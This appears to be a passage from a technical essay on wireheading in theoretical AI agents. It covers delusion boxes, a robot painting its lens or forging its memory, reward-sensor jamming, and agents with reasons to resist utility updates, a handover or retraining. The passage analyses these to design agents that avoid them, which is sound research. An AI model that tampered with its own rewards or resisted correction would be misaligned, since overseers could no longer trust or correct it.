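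An agent that has just seen s can predict its next value, unless a coin toss is due. It is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so its average utility is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

If the agent keeps overwriting o, it never finds out how the tosses came out, and its average drops to 0.5.

The figure of 0.875 applies when the agent sees the current value of s before it guesses the next one. In Hibbard's general framework, the agent sends each action before it receives that step's observation, so it must guess two steps ahead. Two of every four guesses are then no better than chance, and the average falls to 0.75, which is still higher than the average from overwriting.

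The learned model lets the utility depend on s instead of o. If the utility compared the guess with o, the agent could use the delusion box to write its own guess into o and score 1 at every step. It would then use the box permanently, even though its world and knowledge had not changed.

But Hibbard's example proves slightly less than it seems to, because it compares an agent that watches only with one that *keeps* overwriting its observations. The counter is perfectly regular, so a trained agent knows when each toss is due, and one observation after the toss gives it all the information it needs for the round. It could overwrite the other three observations and still average 0.875, so its utility function gives it no reason either to do this or to avoid it.

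### When it pays to keep looking

Hibbard generalizes from the examples, arguing that agents like these have to sharpen the probabilities in the averaging formula to get more utility, which requires them to keep observing.

This claim is too broad as stated. Sharper probabilities don't raise the average of something the agent can't influence. Suppose the utility in the first example were 1 whenever r is true, whatever the agent guessed. In the long run r is true half the time, so the agent would expect 0.5 per step with its sensors on or off. In Hibbard's version, the agent benefits from watching because it can adjust its guess to what it sees.

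Kaelbling states this more generally: the best value an agent can achieve is a convex function of its beliefs, so on average it does at least as well after learning something as before. It does strictly better only when what it learns could change what it should do. Even then, the information is worth getting only if the gain exceeds the utility lost in getting it. If each look lowered the utility of the agent in the first example by more than 0.01, the agent would do better to skip one occasionally. A clean lens helps the prospecting robot decide where to dig, so the robot has a similar reason to keep its lens clean until it has no such decisions left to make.

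Hibbard points out a related gap. If a world is deterministic, an agent that has learned how it works can calculate every later state, and its utility function no longer favors observing. He replies in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent will predict it perfectly. This reply works only if the randomness affects something that the agent's decisions depend on. The second example has a truly random coin toss in every round, and the agent can still ignore three observations out of four.

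Hibbard also acknowledges that he has two examples and no theorem that covers a broad class of agents. Both examples are favorable, because the agent learns a correct model before its mature utility function takes over, and its actions can affect only what it observes and guesses, not the state of the world. A prospecting robot, by contrast, moves rocks and may misidentify them. In a 2013 note, Hibbard wrote that agents with inaccurate models will have failures much simpler than wireheading. He gave the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

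### Would the agent rewrite its own utility function?

An agent that leaves its sensors alone might still replace its utility function with one that the delusion box could satisfy. To rule this out, Hibbard lets the agent choose two things at each step: an action and the policy that will choose its later actions. A policy π that responds to history h with action a′ and next policy π′ has the value

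value(π, h) = u(h) + γ · value(π′, ha′)

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1 that discounts the future, and value(π′, ha′) averages over the possible observations as before. The agent's own policy, π*, always picks the action and next policy with the highest value. The utility function u in this formula is the agent's current one. A new policy might pursue a different goal, but it gets no credit for succeeding at it.

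Hibbard proves that π* never replaces itself. Suppose it replaced itself with some π′ that had a strictly higher value. Then π′ would have to do better than π*, as measured by u, after at least one possible observation. This is impossible because π* already makes the best available choice after every history.

The proof assumes that the discount γ is constant, that the environment cannot read or change the agent's code, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Ring and Orseau drop the second assumption in the second half of their paper. Hibbard defends the third by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no gain.

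Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that Hibbard's result depends on that assumption. Because it settles every tie in favor of staying the same, he has shown only that one of the agent's optimal policies avoids self-modification. His statement is true even of an agent that ignores how a modification would affect its later behavior, though such an agent is indifferent to modifying itself and might wreck its own circuitry by accident. The paper proves a stronger result, that if an agent foresees the effects of a modification and judges the future by its current utility function, every optimal policy makes only harmless modifications, however the agent breaks ties.

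Its example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug, so that typing a certain command would set the agent's utility to 1 forever. The agent types the command if it scores each future by the utility function it will have then, but not if it uses its current function, because it expects to win fewer games after typing it. Hibbard similarly explains why he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict. He cares about his health and his wife now, and his model of the world predicts that addiction would harm both by making him stop valuing them.

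The proof doesn't depend on a model-based utility function, so it applies equally to an agent that values its reward. That agent would keep its goal just as firmly and go on using the delusion box. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent altering the chess program to report wins that never happened.

The result is also a problem for Hibbard's own design, which needs the utility function to change. As the agent improves its model, it should recompute the utility function defined on that model. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* concedes that the agent might calculate that it would score higher under its current function if it removed these updates. The switch at step M raises the same problem, because an agent that uses its training utility to plan beyond M has a reason to prevent the switch and remain an explorer.

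Hibbard later proposed dividing the work between two agents. The first only fits a model to a record of past interactions and reports the result. Separate, limited agents that talk with people supply the actions in that record. The first agent makes no plans, and its report can't change a record that is already complete, so it has no way to delay the handover. The second agent then acts using a utility function defined on the finished model. This solves the problem of the switch at M. But the second agent will also need better models as it learns more, and whenever a new model would change which outcomes its utility function favors, the agent has the same reason to resist the update.

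## Can a utility over worlds be rewritten as a utility over histories?

Anyone who knows the agent's prior can rewrite a utility over worlds as a utility over histories that leads to the same choices. Hibbard's formula averages over the states that the world might be in and assigns one number to each history, as a utility over histories does. In this sense, the robot that values gold is a robot with complicated preferences over histories. But the new function has to take the agent's actions as input, and it works only for that prior.

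### Moving the utility inside the sum

Mennen's 2012 variant of AIXI replaces the total reward with U(q, a₁ … aₘ), which depends on the environment program q and all the agent's actions. This function seems incompatible with AIXI's usual formula, which multiplies the reward in each possible future by that future's probability and has no term for individual programs.

But each probability is itself a sum over programs, apart from a divisor that is the same for every future and so changes no decision. Each future therefore contributes

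(total reward) · (the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over every program q that would print it)

which equals

the sum of (total reward) · 2^(−ℓ(q)) over the same programs

The second line multiplies out the first, which puts the reward next to an individual program, where U can replace it. U doesn't need the observations as a separate input, because a deterministic program can run in only one way on a given series of actions.

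Mennen's approach requires hypotheses that describe what a world contains. If a hypothesis only assigned probabilities to observations, a world with gold in the ground and an otherwise identical world with a perfect imitation would correspond to the same hypothesis, so U could not give them different values.

### Dewey's maximizer

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) objected that an agent built to maximize expected reward will often work against people's goals, because reward is not what people want. One alternative in the paper is the "observation-utility maximizer", which evaluates each possible future with a function of the complete history. The name is misleading because the history includes the agent's actions as well as its observations, so this report calls the agent's utility history-based.

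Dewey shows that this class contains every possible agent, because the utility takes actions as input. For any rule for choosing actions, we can define a utility that is 1 if every action in the history is the one the rule would have chosen, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximizes this utility follows the rule, so even pointless behavior maximizes some utility of this kind.

So it means little that some history utility reproduces an agent's behavior. A useful rewriting should also give every plan, including the bad ones, the same value as the original utility does, and a designer should be able to write it down without first working out what the agent will do.

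### The lemma and its proof

Heinisch, who had earlier given AIXI a utility function over histories, answered Mennen with a short lemma that does both. Let h be a complete history, covering the agent's whole life, and let ρ(h) again be the total prior weight of the programs that fit it. Define

u(h) = (the sum of U(q, a₁ … aₘ) · 2^(−ℓ(q)) over every program q that fits h) / ρ(h)

This is the average of the world utility over the programs that the agent still considers possible at the end of its life, weighted by their probabilities at that time. The lemma states that, for a fixed prior, an agent that maximizes u chooses the same actions as one that maximizes U.

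The proof works for any policy, meaning a rule that picks an action after each history. Running a program against the policy produces exactly one complete history, so we can group the programs by the history they produce. The expected value of U is the sum of U · 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs, which we can compute group by group. The group for history h contributes the numerator of the fraction above, which equals u(h) · ρ(h). Since ρ(h) is the probability that this policy leads to h, up to a constant that is the same for every policy, adding up these contributions gives the expected value of u. Each policy therefore has the same expected utility under U as under u, so the same policies are optimal. The argument also works partway through the agent's life, using only the programs that fit the history so far.

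Rewriting a utility over histories as a utility over worlds is easier. Let U(q, a₁ … aₘ) be the utility of the history that the program q produces when it receives those actions. Every history utility is therefore a world utility that gives equal value to programs that print the same observations in response to the same actions.

The same averaging applies to the value learner, the agent that Dewey recommends. It starts out unsure which utility function to maximize and treats its history as evidence. Its designer has to specify what counts as evidence. The agent weights each candidate function by its probability given the history, and the weighted average is again a single function of the history.

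Everitt and Hutter's measure of misalignment uses a similar conversion, but it averages with the true environment's probabilities, while the lemma uses the agent's prior. If the agent is wrong about the world, the two conversions can therefore produce different utilities over histories from the same world utility.

### The robot's numbers

Suppose the prospecting robot takes only one action in its lifetime. If it digs, it sees yellow half the time, and any yellow metal it digs up is gold with probability 0.9. If it paints its lens, it always sees yellow and obtains no gold. The table shows what three utility functions assign to each case, with the history utility from the lemma in the last column.

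| Case | Probability, given the action | Utility of seeing yellow | Utility of obtaining gold | Rewritten utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digs, sees yellow, has gold | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Digs, sees yellow, has look-alike | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Digs, sees no yellow | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paints, sees yellow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that values seeing yellow expects 0.5 from digging and 1 from painting, so it paints. One that values gold expects 0.45 from digging and 0 from painting, so it digs. The rewritten utility can't distinguish the first two cases, because they are the same history, so it gives both the average:

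(0.45 · 1 + 0.05 · 0) / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9

The expected value of digging is then 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.45, as before, and painting is still worth 0.

The rewritten utility gives a yellow image 0.9 after digging and 0 after painting. These histories differ only in the action, so a function of observations alone would have to give both the same number, x. Let y be the number it gives an image without yellow. Digging is then worth 0.5x + 0.5y, painting is worth x, and leaving the lens cap on is worth y. The robot that values gold ranks digging above both alternatives. No function of observations can do this, because the average of x and y can't be greater than both. Observation-based utility functions are therefore a narrower class than utility functions over histories, and the lemma does not extend to them.

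A designer might try to get around this by including a copy of each command in the robot's next observation, so that the observations contain the actions. This works only as long as the copy is accurate, and a delusion box can rewrite the copy along with the rest of the observation. The agent's own record of its actions doesn't pass through the box. In Ring and Orseau's model, the program for the box is part of the action, so the program stays in the history whatever the box outputs.

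A designer could in principle have written down the right-hand column directly. This is easy for one action and two images. For a long life, the designer would have to decide what every possible series of images probably shows after every possible series of actions, and could easily get this wrong. For example, a designer who wants the agent to rescue a princess might give a high utility to histories that look like a rescue, and the agent might find that the easiest way to produce such a history is to play a video game. With a world-directed utility, the designer still has to say what counts as a rescue, but the agent works out which images indicate one.

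### Beliefs inside the goal

The 0.9 in the rewritten utility is the robot's belief about how often yellow metal is gold. Consider a second robot that also expects to see yellow half the time when it digs, but believes that yellow metal is gold only 60% of the time. The two robots agree on the probability of every observation after every action. Suppose each can also sift an old spoil heap, which is certain to yield gold worth 0.4.

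If both robots have the same world utility, the first digs because it expects 0.45 from digging and 0.4 from sifting. The second expects only 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.3 from digging, so it sifts. But if the second robot is given the history utility that the lemma produced for the first, it digs too. That utility function assigns 0.9 to dug-up yellow metal, whatever the robot believes about the metal, so the robot expects 0.45 from digging. To restore its original choice, the designer would have to recalculate the 0.9 as 0.6, whereas with a world-directed utility the designer would only have to correct the prior.

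Ordinary learning doesn't cause this problem, because the evidence is already in the history. Suppose the first robot can run a perfect assay on the metal. The rewritten utility gives 1 to a history in which yellow metal passes and 0 to one in which it fails, and before the test their probability-weighted average is 0.9. If the result could change what the robot does next, the robot has the same reason to run the assay as it had under the original utility. The rewriting fails only when someone replaces the prior itself.

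Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* shows that the rewriting also fails to preserve Bayesian regret. Theorists often judge a learning agent by this measure, which is how much less utility the agent expects than one that knew the true environment from the start. For example, suppose a robot can dig in either of two pits, one with gold and one with a perfect look-alike. It thinks each arrangement is equally likely, and it can't learn from any observation which is right. An agent that knew where the gold was would get a utility of 1 per dig, while the robot gets 0.5 on average, so its regret is 0.5 per dig.

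Replacing the utility with its average given the history makes every dig worth 0.5, whichever pit the robot chooses. The informed agent also gets 0.5 per dig, so the regret is 0, even though the robot still misses the gold half the time. Kosoy explains that the informed agent now knows how its environment behaves but has to calculate its reward as though it didn't. The robot's choices and expected utility haven't changed, but the regret no longer includes the utility it loses through ignorance. Kosoy adds that the averaged reward is a more complicated function than the original, so a general-purpose learning algorithm might need far more computation to maximize it.

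### Rewards that an experiment could reveal

To rule out cases like the two pits, Kosoy defines rewards on instrumental states. An instrumental state is a complete list of the probabilities of the agent's future observations under every possible course of action. Two states of a model with the same list count as one instrumental state, so they get the same reward. A reward function on instrumental states has to be continuous. It also has to give a random mixture of two states the weighted average of their rewards, because no experiment could distinguish the mixture from a single state with the averaged probabilities.

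Kosoy proves that for every such reward function, there is an experiment that estimates the reward. The agent follows a policy that is certain to finish, and the result is an unbiased estimate of the reward in the environment's state when the experiment began. The estimate is correct on average, though a single run may be far off.

The experiment may also interfere with the goal. In Kosoy's example, an agent wants paperclips to exist inside a closed box. Levers on the outside control machinery that bends scrap metal, and the agent gets only hints of its progress from the sounds. It can open a shutter and look in, but this makes the machinery thrash about and ruin whatever it has made, so the agent has to work mostly without looking and check its methods only occasionally. Its goal can't be described as a total of what it observes, since the paperclips are more likely to survive when it isn't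 looking. Kosoy also derives a bound on the regret of an agent with this kind of reward, assuming that the agent can always see which state it is in, though not what that state is worth, and that no mistake is irreversible.

The definition of instrumental rewards doesn't rule out tampering. The probability that the next image will be yellow is a permissible reward function, and painting the lens yellow raises that probability. A designer still has to choose a function that tracks the gold, for example one based on what an assay would show.

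Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on both the instrumental state and the history so far. These raise the same difficulty as Dewey's maximizer, because for any prior and any policy, one can construct such a reward that makes the policy optimal. Being optimal for some reward of this kind is therefore no sign of intelligence. Kosoy considers rewards that depend on the state alone a better model of goal-directed behavior.

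This narrower class excludes at least one reasonable goal. A bodyguard robot, for example, might be able to save its client only by blocking a bullet that will destroy the robot. If every moment after the robot's death counts as the same blank observation, all those moments are one instrumental state, and the robot can't assign more value to the ones in which the client is alive. A utility over worlds can assign them more value. The rewritten utility over histories can also represent the goal, because the lemma sets the utility of a history, even one that ends with the robot's death, to the probability that the client survives. If that probability is 0.8 when the robot blocks the bullet and 0.1 when it stands aside, the robot blocks the bullet. Kosoy notes that giving different rewards to states that look the same would allow such goals, but the agent would no longer be guaranteed to be able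 to learn to act well.

### Lives that end and lives that don't

A history can also end early because the environment program stops printing observations. The probabilities of the possible next observations then add up to less than 1, so a utility over histories needs a rule for the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter compare two rules. The first treats the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying and assigns utilities to histories that end. The second treats it as ignorance about what comes next and evaluates a policy by the worst possible continuation of the history.

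The choice can reverse a decision. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, one action always pays a reward of 1. The other pays 2, but half the time it ends the interaction before paying. A reward at step t counts for 2^(−t) of its face value. Always taking the safe action is worth 1. If a history that ends is worth only the rewards already received, always taking the risky action is worth

2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

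so the agent plays safe. Suppose instead that the missing probability stands for ignorance. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation pays 1 at every later step. This adds another 2/3, and always taking the risky action is now worth 4/3, more than the safe one. The two rules agree if 0 is the lowest possible reward, because the worst continuation then pays no more than death. Mennen's U needs a rule too, since it has to give some value to a program that stops.

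If the agent can live forever, the problem with the button returns. The button pays 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses it at step t, so an agent that keeps waiting for a better payoff never presses it and gets 0. Mennen suggests that an agent with a utility function like this choose a policy at the start whose value is within some tiny distance of the supremum, and then stick to it.

Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition avoids the problem because it guarantees that an optimal policy exists. Take a sequence of policies whose values approach the highest attainable. The agent has finitely many possible actions, so infinitely many of these policies choose the same first action. Of those, infinitely many also respond in the same way to each possible first observation, and so on. The choices fixed this way make up a limiting policy, and continuity ensures that its value is the limit of the sequence's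 values, so it is optimal. In the button example, the policies "press at step 10", "press at step 100" and so on have the limit "never press". Their utilities approach 1, but the limit's utility is 0, which violates continuity.

Wyeth and Hutter write that their framework covers Mennen's proposal. The lemma supports this if the agent's life has a fixed length, but if its life is endless, the rewritten utility may not be continuous. Suppose that gold stays yellow forever, while every counterfeit eventually turns green, with no limit on how long that can take. Let U be 1 if the metal is gold and 0 if it is counterfeit, whatever the agent does. Mennen's continuity condition applies only to changes in the actions, so U satisfies it, and Mennen proves that an optimal policy exists. But the rewritten utility is 1 for a history that stays yellow forever and 0 for one that eventually turns green,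 so no finite run of yellow observations determines its value. Wyeth and Hutter's existence theorem therefore doesn't cover this function, though a different history utility might produce the same choices.

### What happens to computability

For AIXI's prior, an algorithm can approximate ρ(h) from below but can't compute it exactly. The algorithm runs all programs in parallel and adds a program's weight to the total once that program has printed the observations in h. The total can only rise, but we can never be sure it is final, because no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will eventually print those observations.

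The rewritten utility divides one such total by another, so its estimate can rise or fall as more programs finish. Suppose that, among the programs found so far to fit a history, those with gold have a total weight of 0.3 and those with the look-alike have a total weight of 0.1. The estimate is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If a look-alike program of weight 0.2 then finishes, the estimate falls to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If a gold program of weight 0.2 finishes after that, it rises to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The estimates converge on the right answer, but none of them is guaranteed to be a lower bound. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, under their worst-case rule, the value of a policy can be approached from below if the utility function and the history's probabilities can be. The rewritten utility generally doesn't meet this condition, even if the original U is easy to compute.

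This limits the agent less than it seems to, because the agent needs only the product u(h) · ρ(h), in which the multiplication cancels the division. The product is Mennen's sum over programs, which an algorithm can approximate from below if U is computable and never negative. A robot with a small, finite set of hypotheses can calculate its rewritten utility exactly, as in the table.

### Does a well-specified agent avoid the delusion box?

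Under the second lemma in the reply to Mennen, an agent with a well-specified utility function does not choose to build a delusion box. The proof assumes that a single action builds the box in some environment programs and does something else in the others, and that the agent can take this action only at its last step. It also assumes that the designers have identified the programs in which the action builds a box and have given the action no utility there. Those programs then add nothing to the action's expected value, so if the agent takes the action, it does so for what the action achieves in the other programs.

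The proof depends entirely on the last assumption. A program contains a delusion box if some of its machinery changes what the agent receives. AIXI's prior includes infinitely many such programs, and none of them are labeled. The designers would have to recognize them all, including those that tamper in ways nobody has thought of. This is no easier than writing a perfect ban on tampering into a utility over histories.

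But the designers don't need to recognize boxes if they can recognize gold. The robot in the table gets 0 for painting because painting produces no gold, and nobody had to classify paint as a form of delusion. Mennen relies on this when pointing out that AIXI considers both a program and any other program that only imitates its output. As long as U measures the right thing inside each program, the imitation gets no credit. A correct measure of gold would also cover forms of tampering the designers had never imagined, which a list of known boxes can't do. However, U has to identify the gold correctly in every program the agent might consider, and the agent will exploit any mistake.

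A measure of gold also avoids a problem with the list. A colored filter that makes gold easier to spot changes the robot's observations before they reach it, just as a delusion box does. If the designers gave no utility to any action that alters the observations, the robot would refuse the filter, whereas a robot that values gold would use it to find more.

Even with a perfect U, the lemma doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay out of the box. Suppose the robot finds a switch. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the switch would feed its camera false images and a 70% chance that it would open a rich vein of gold, worth 0.8. Using the switch has an expected utility of 0.7 · 0.8 = 0.56, compared with 0.45 for digging, so the robot uses it and may end up deluded. In the proof, this can happen only at the last step, when the agent has no decisions left to make. A robot that made the same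 gamble earlier would have to keep planning with images that might be false.

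## Can an agent that values the world still deceive itself?

A robot that values gold can come to believe in gold that isn't there. It may be mistaken because it has never tested the yellow metal in its area and assumes it is all gold. It may corrupt its observations by painting its lens. Or it may corrupt whatever it uses to interpret them, for example by deleting its memory of the painting or editing its model so that anything yellow counts as gold.

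Any agent that learns from limited evidence will make honest mistakes, but it has no reason to preserve them. A robot that wants gold benefits from finding out that its hoard is the look-alike. It gains nothing by painting its lens as long as it remembers doing so. Deleting the memory is harder to rule out, because the robot would no longer know that it had painted the lens. In Hibbard's proposal, the agent computes utility from its model, but an agent that plans ahead expects its model to change.

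### Present model or future model

The robot compares plans by predicting the outcome of each one and assigning it a utility. It can evaluate the outcome with its current model or with the model it predicts it will have after carrying out the plan. Suppose again that digging turns up yellow metal half the time, and that the metal is gold with probability 0.9, but that the robot can also paint its lens yellow and then overwrite its memory with a record of an ordinary dig. If it does so, it will see yellow, remember a clean lens, and conclude that it probably has gold.

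| Plan | Score by the present model | Expected score by the future model |
|---|---|---|
| Dig | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Paint the lens and remember it | 0 | 0 |
| Paint the lens and forge the memory | 0 | 0.9 |

A robot that uses its present model digs for gold, but one that uses its future model paints the lens and forges the record, even though its utility function refers only to gold. It has in effect built a delusion box that covers its memory as well as its camera.

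The future model usually contains more information than the present one, even though the present model seems the obvious choice. *Value learners & wireheading*, a LessWrong post about the value learners that Dewey recommends, gives the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who is equally likely to be at home or at work. The drone has one utility function for each case and can ask which one applies, for a small penalty. If it averages the two functions now, a delivery to either place is worth 0.5 whatever it learns, so asking seems not to be worth the penalty. If it uses the function it will have after asking, a delivery to the right place is worth 1.

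The drone can get the same answer from its present beliefs if it considers each case separately before averaging. The customer is at home or at work with probability 0.5 each, and in either case the drone will learn which and fly there, so both branches are worth 1. An agent that scores by its present model can therefore still value information, provided the model covers what it might learn and how it would respond.

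### Why an ideal reasoner can't gain by fooling itself

For an ideal Bayesian with perfect memory, the choice makes no difference, because the two scores are always equal. Let a be a plan and o everything the robot might observe while carrying it out. The robot's credence in gold, meaning the probability it gives to having gold, will on average be

the sum, over every o, of P(o | a) · P(gold | a, o)

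Each term equals P(gold and o | a), so the sum is P(gold | a), which is the robot's current credence that the plan will leave it with gold.

At the earlier site with a 10% chance of gold, where a clean lens is right 90% of the time, the robot sees yellow with probability 0.18, which raises its credence to 0.5. Otherwise its credence falls to 0.01/0.82, or about 0.012. The average is

0.18 · 0.5 + 0.82 · (0.01/0.82) = 0.1

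which is where it started. The robot can expect to become more confident that it has gold only by doing something that makes gold more likely, such as digging. The same calculation works for any utility that depends on the state of the world.

Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the rule with a fridge. Deciding to look inside should not change someone's belief about whether it contains milk, but seeing milk should. Someone who looked inside while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes would break the rule unless they took the picture into account.

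This averaging rule keeps an agent's beliefs consistent over time, but it doesn't make them true. A robot that mistakes paint for lens cleaner will still cover its lens, because doing so scores well under its present model. The rule also depends on two conditions that a real machine may not meet. The agent must form its later credence by updating its present one on what actually happened, and the score must be an average over everything the agent considers possible.

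### Forged memories

Forging the record violates the condition about what actually happened, because the later robot reasons from a dig that never took place. It has a credence of 0.9 that there is gold, while the earlier robot, which knew about the paint, expected none.

A later robot that knows its own design might suspect this. Suppose that robots like it find paint half the time, and always paint their lenses and forge a record when they do. The rest of the time they dig. A record of yellow metal under a clean lens is then a forgery with probability 0.5, or a real dig with probability 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25. Only the real digs can yield gold, so the robot's credence on reading such a record should be

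(0.25 · 0.9) / (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.3

The later self's suspicion lowers the score for forging from 0.9 to 0.3. Digging scores 0.15, because a robot that finds paint and digs anyway gets a yellow record only half the time, and its later self distrusts that record just as much. A robot that scores its actions by its future model therefore still forges.

The averaging rule holds here for a robot that doesn't yet know whether it will find paint. Its present credence in gold is 0.5 · 0.45 = 0.225, and its expected later credence is also 0.75 · 0.3 = 0.225. The rule fails for a robot that has found the paint, because the forgery destroys its knowledge that it found it.

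In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring study agents whose memory the environment can rewrite. An agent can prove that a record is false if the record contains an action the agent would not have taken. But an environment can keep altering the memory indefinitely without being detected by this test. For example, it could let the agent act for ten steps, delete the last five from memory, change the last remaining observation, and repeat. The remaining record always matches the agent's way of choosing actions.

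A reliable clock would expose this trick, because the record would be too short. Orseau and Ring argue that even with a clock, an environment can deceive some reward-seeking and prediction-seeking agents forever. These agents eventually settle into predictable behavior, so the environment can calculate what they would have done and write it into the record. Orseau and Ring argue that the knowledge-seeking agent is harder to fool, because no environment can predict its actions consistently enough to keep forging its record.

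A robot that forges its own record has a similar advantage over its later self, because it can work out what it would have done. It would also need to delete its discovery of the paint from the record. If it always uses paint when it finds some, a record of it finding paint and digging anyway would reveal the forgery.

Better reasoning can't always make up for lost memory. In another of Orseau and Ring's examples, the environment keeps returning the agent to the same memory state and rewards it only for an action that differs from its second action. A deterministic agent does the same thing each time it is in the same state, so it never earns a reward. If there are two possible actions, an agent that chooses by tossing a coin earns a reward half the time.

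### Scoring by the most probable model

An agent can also gain by shaping its beliefs even when its memory is intact and all its updates are correct. This happens if it plans with all its hypotheses but scores each future using only the most probable hypothesis.

Suppose the robot has a nugget, with credence 0.6 that it is gold and 0.4 that it is the look-alike. A free assay would settle the question. The robot's score is 1 if its most probable model at the end contains gold, and 0 otherwise. If it refuses to look, the gold model stays ahead, and the score is 1. If it looks, it expects

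0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.6

The robot refuses the assay because the scoring rule rounds 0.6 up to 1, and the assay could undo that rounding. It would give up as much as 0.4 of utility to avoid the assay, even though avoiding it doesn't make the nugget any more likely to be gold.

With the credences reversed, the robot wants to test the nugget, but it prefers a bad test. If it doesn't test, its score is 0. A perfect assay raises the expected score to 0.4. Suppose it can instead choose a sloppy assay that passes all gold and 66% of look-alikes. The nugget passes with probability 0.4 + 0.6 · 0.66 = 0.796, and the robot's credence in gold after a pass is 0.4/0.796, just over one half. The robot can therefore expect a score of about 0.8 from a nugget that has only a 40% chance of being gold. It achieves this without lying to itself, just by choosing which test to run.

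Hibbard's own agent in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* avoids this mismatch because it also predicts with its single most probable model. It predicts that the assay will confirm the gold, so looking and not looking both score 1. The mismatch appears if a designer improves the predictions by restoring the other hypotheses but still computes utility from the most probable model alone. Averaging the utility over the same hypotheses with the same weights fixes this. Both options then score 0.6, and the robot looks whenever the result could help it decide what to do.

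### Hibbard's extra arguments

Hibbard's two-argument utility function makes the choice of model explicit:

u(hₘ, h) = the utility of history h, according to the model inferred from hₘ

Here hₘ is the agent's history up to step m, and h is any longer history it might bring about. Events after step m cannot change the model used to evaluate h. When the robot considers painting its lens and forging its memory, h contains both commands, so the present model predicts that there will be no gold.

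This works only if h is the sequence of events that would really occur, not the record the robot would have afterwards. In Hibbard's framework the two are always the same, because every later decision takes the whole history as input, so the framework can't represent memory loss. A planner that allowed for memory loss would have to consider both the real events and the robot's later record of them. It would then have another reason not to forge the record, since a robot that falsely believes it has gold may stop digging.

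The fixed model also has to be good enough at step m, and it gets out of date. An agent can't use its present model to judge whether a different one would predict better. Hibbard argues that the agent has to find better models from its history, and that this learning is part of the agent's definition, not an action it chooses. The agent's current utility function may still give it a reason to resist this learning.

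Hibbard uses the same idea to protect people. In his later design, the agent's model contains simulated people who rate possible futures from 0 to 1, and the average rating is the utility. If people in the simulated future gave the ratings, the agent could raise its utility by altering them until they approved of everything. Hibbard therefore adds a third argument that specifies what time the raters come from. The agent shows an interactive picture of the future to models of people as they are now, and uses their ratings. This requires models good enough to interview, and people's present opinions may be a poor guide to the value of a future they have explored only in simulation.

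### A rule against misleading evidence

In value reinforcement learning, which Everitt and Hutter proposed in 2016, the agent treats rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function, so it can mislead itself about its goal as well as about the world.

In an example from Everitt and Hutter, a chess-playing agent can either reach a neutral position or lose. It gives credence 2/3 to the correct utility function, which assigns −1 to losing, and 1/3 to another that assigns +1. Both assign 0 to the neutral position. Under its present credences, losing is worth (2/3) · (−1) + (1/3) · 1 = −1/3, so it should avoid losing. But if it loses on purpose and jams its reward sensor at 1, it will see a reward that fits only the function that favors losing. It will then be certain that losing was the goal, so the plan is worth 1 by its later beliefs. Everitt and Hutter prove that without further restrictions,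 this kind of value learner behaves exactly like an ordinary reward maximizer.

Their remedy restricts the agent's actions. For each state, the agent predicts both the reward its sensor will show and the reward the true utility function would give, taking into account its uncertainty about that function. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state the action might lead to. Losing with a jammed sensor fails this test because the sensor is certain to show 1, while the agent assigns only a one-third probability to the true utility function giving a reward of 1.

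Under this restriction, the agent's expected later credence in each utility function equals its present credence. An ideal Bayesian satisfies this condition automatically, but here it limits which actions the agent may take. Everitt and Hutter prove that the value of every permitted action is then its average utility under the agent's present credences. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives, but it can't raise an action's value by manipulating what it will learn.

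An experiment also tested the idea in a toy world with five situations and four sensor conditions: working, reversed, jammed at the lowest reward, and jammed at the highest. A reward maximizer always chose the sensor jammed at the highest reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent was allowed to choose only options with a working sensor.

Unlike an explicit ban, this approach doesn't require the designer to list the ways of tampering. But the theorem assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor works, that at least one permitted action exists, and that sensors fail only when the agent makes them fail. It also assumes that the candidate utility functions don't favor tampering. A function that assigns value based only on what the sensor shows would fit every reward, genuine or fake, and if it had enough weight, the agent would tamper. The theorem also covers only one action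 followed by one reward. There is no later decision for a forged memory to influence, so the theorem can't settle the case of the robot that overwrites its record.

### Tracing the incentives

A 2021 revision of the paper on reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues models agents that act over many steps. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what, from the agent's actions through the state of the world to its rewards. However capable an agent is, it can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward. The existence of such a path doesn't prove that the agent has that reason.

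Everitt and colleagues describe a version of their rocks-and-diamonds grid in which the agent sees only four squares and can tape pictures of diamonds to its lens. If the reward function counts visible diamonds, the agent gets the most reward by covering its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. They also examine Hibbard's alternative, in which the reward depends on the agent's beliefs, meaning the summary of its history that it uses to predict what comes next.

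Such a reward function has to read the agent's beliefs in the predictive model's format. One model might represent 90% confidence in gold as (0.9, 0.1), and another might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number would favor gold under one model and the look-alike under the other, although nothing in the world had changed. Replacing or retraining the model can therefore reverse what the agent pursues.

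Everitt and colleagues compare two ways to plan for this. If the agent expects a later model to guide its later actions, it may have a reason to preserve its present one. Scoring by the present model then gives the robot a new motive for self-deception. It might hide evidence from its later self to prevent a retraining that would redirect its efforts. *Value learners & wireheading* describes a similar case, in which a hedonist who cares only about the next three years takes out a loan that falls due just after that. In two years he will start worrying about repayment, so the best plan by his present standard includes a way to keep his later self from worrying.

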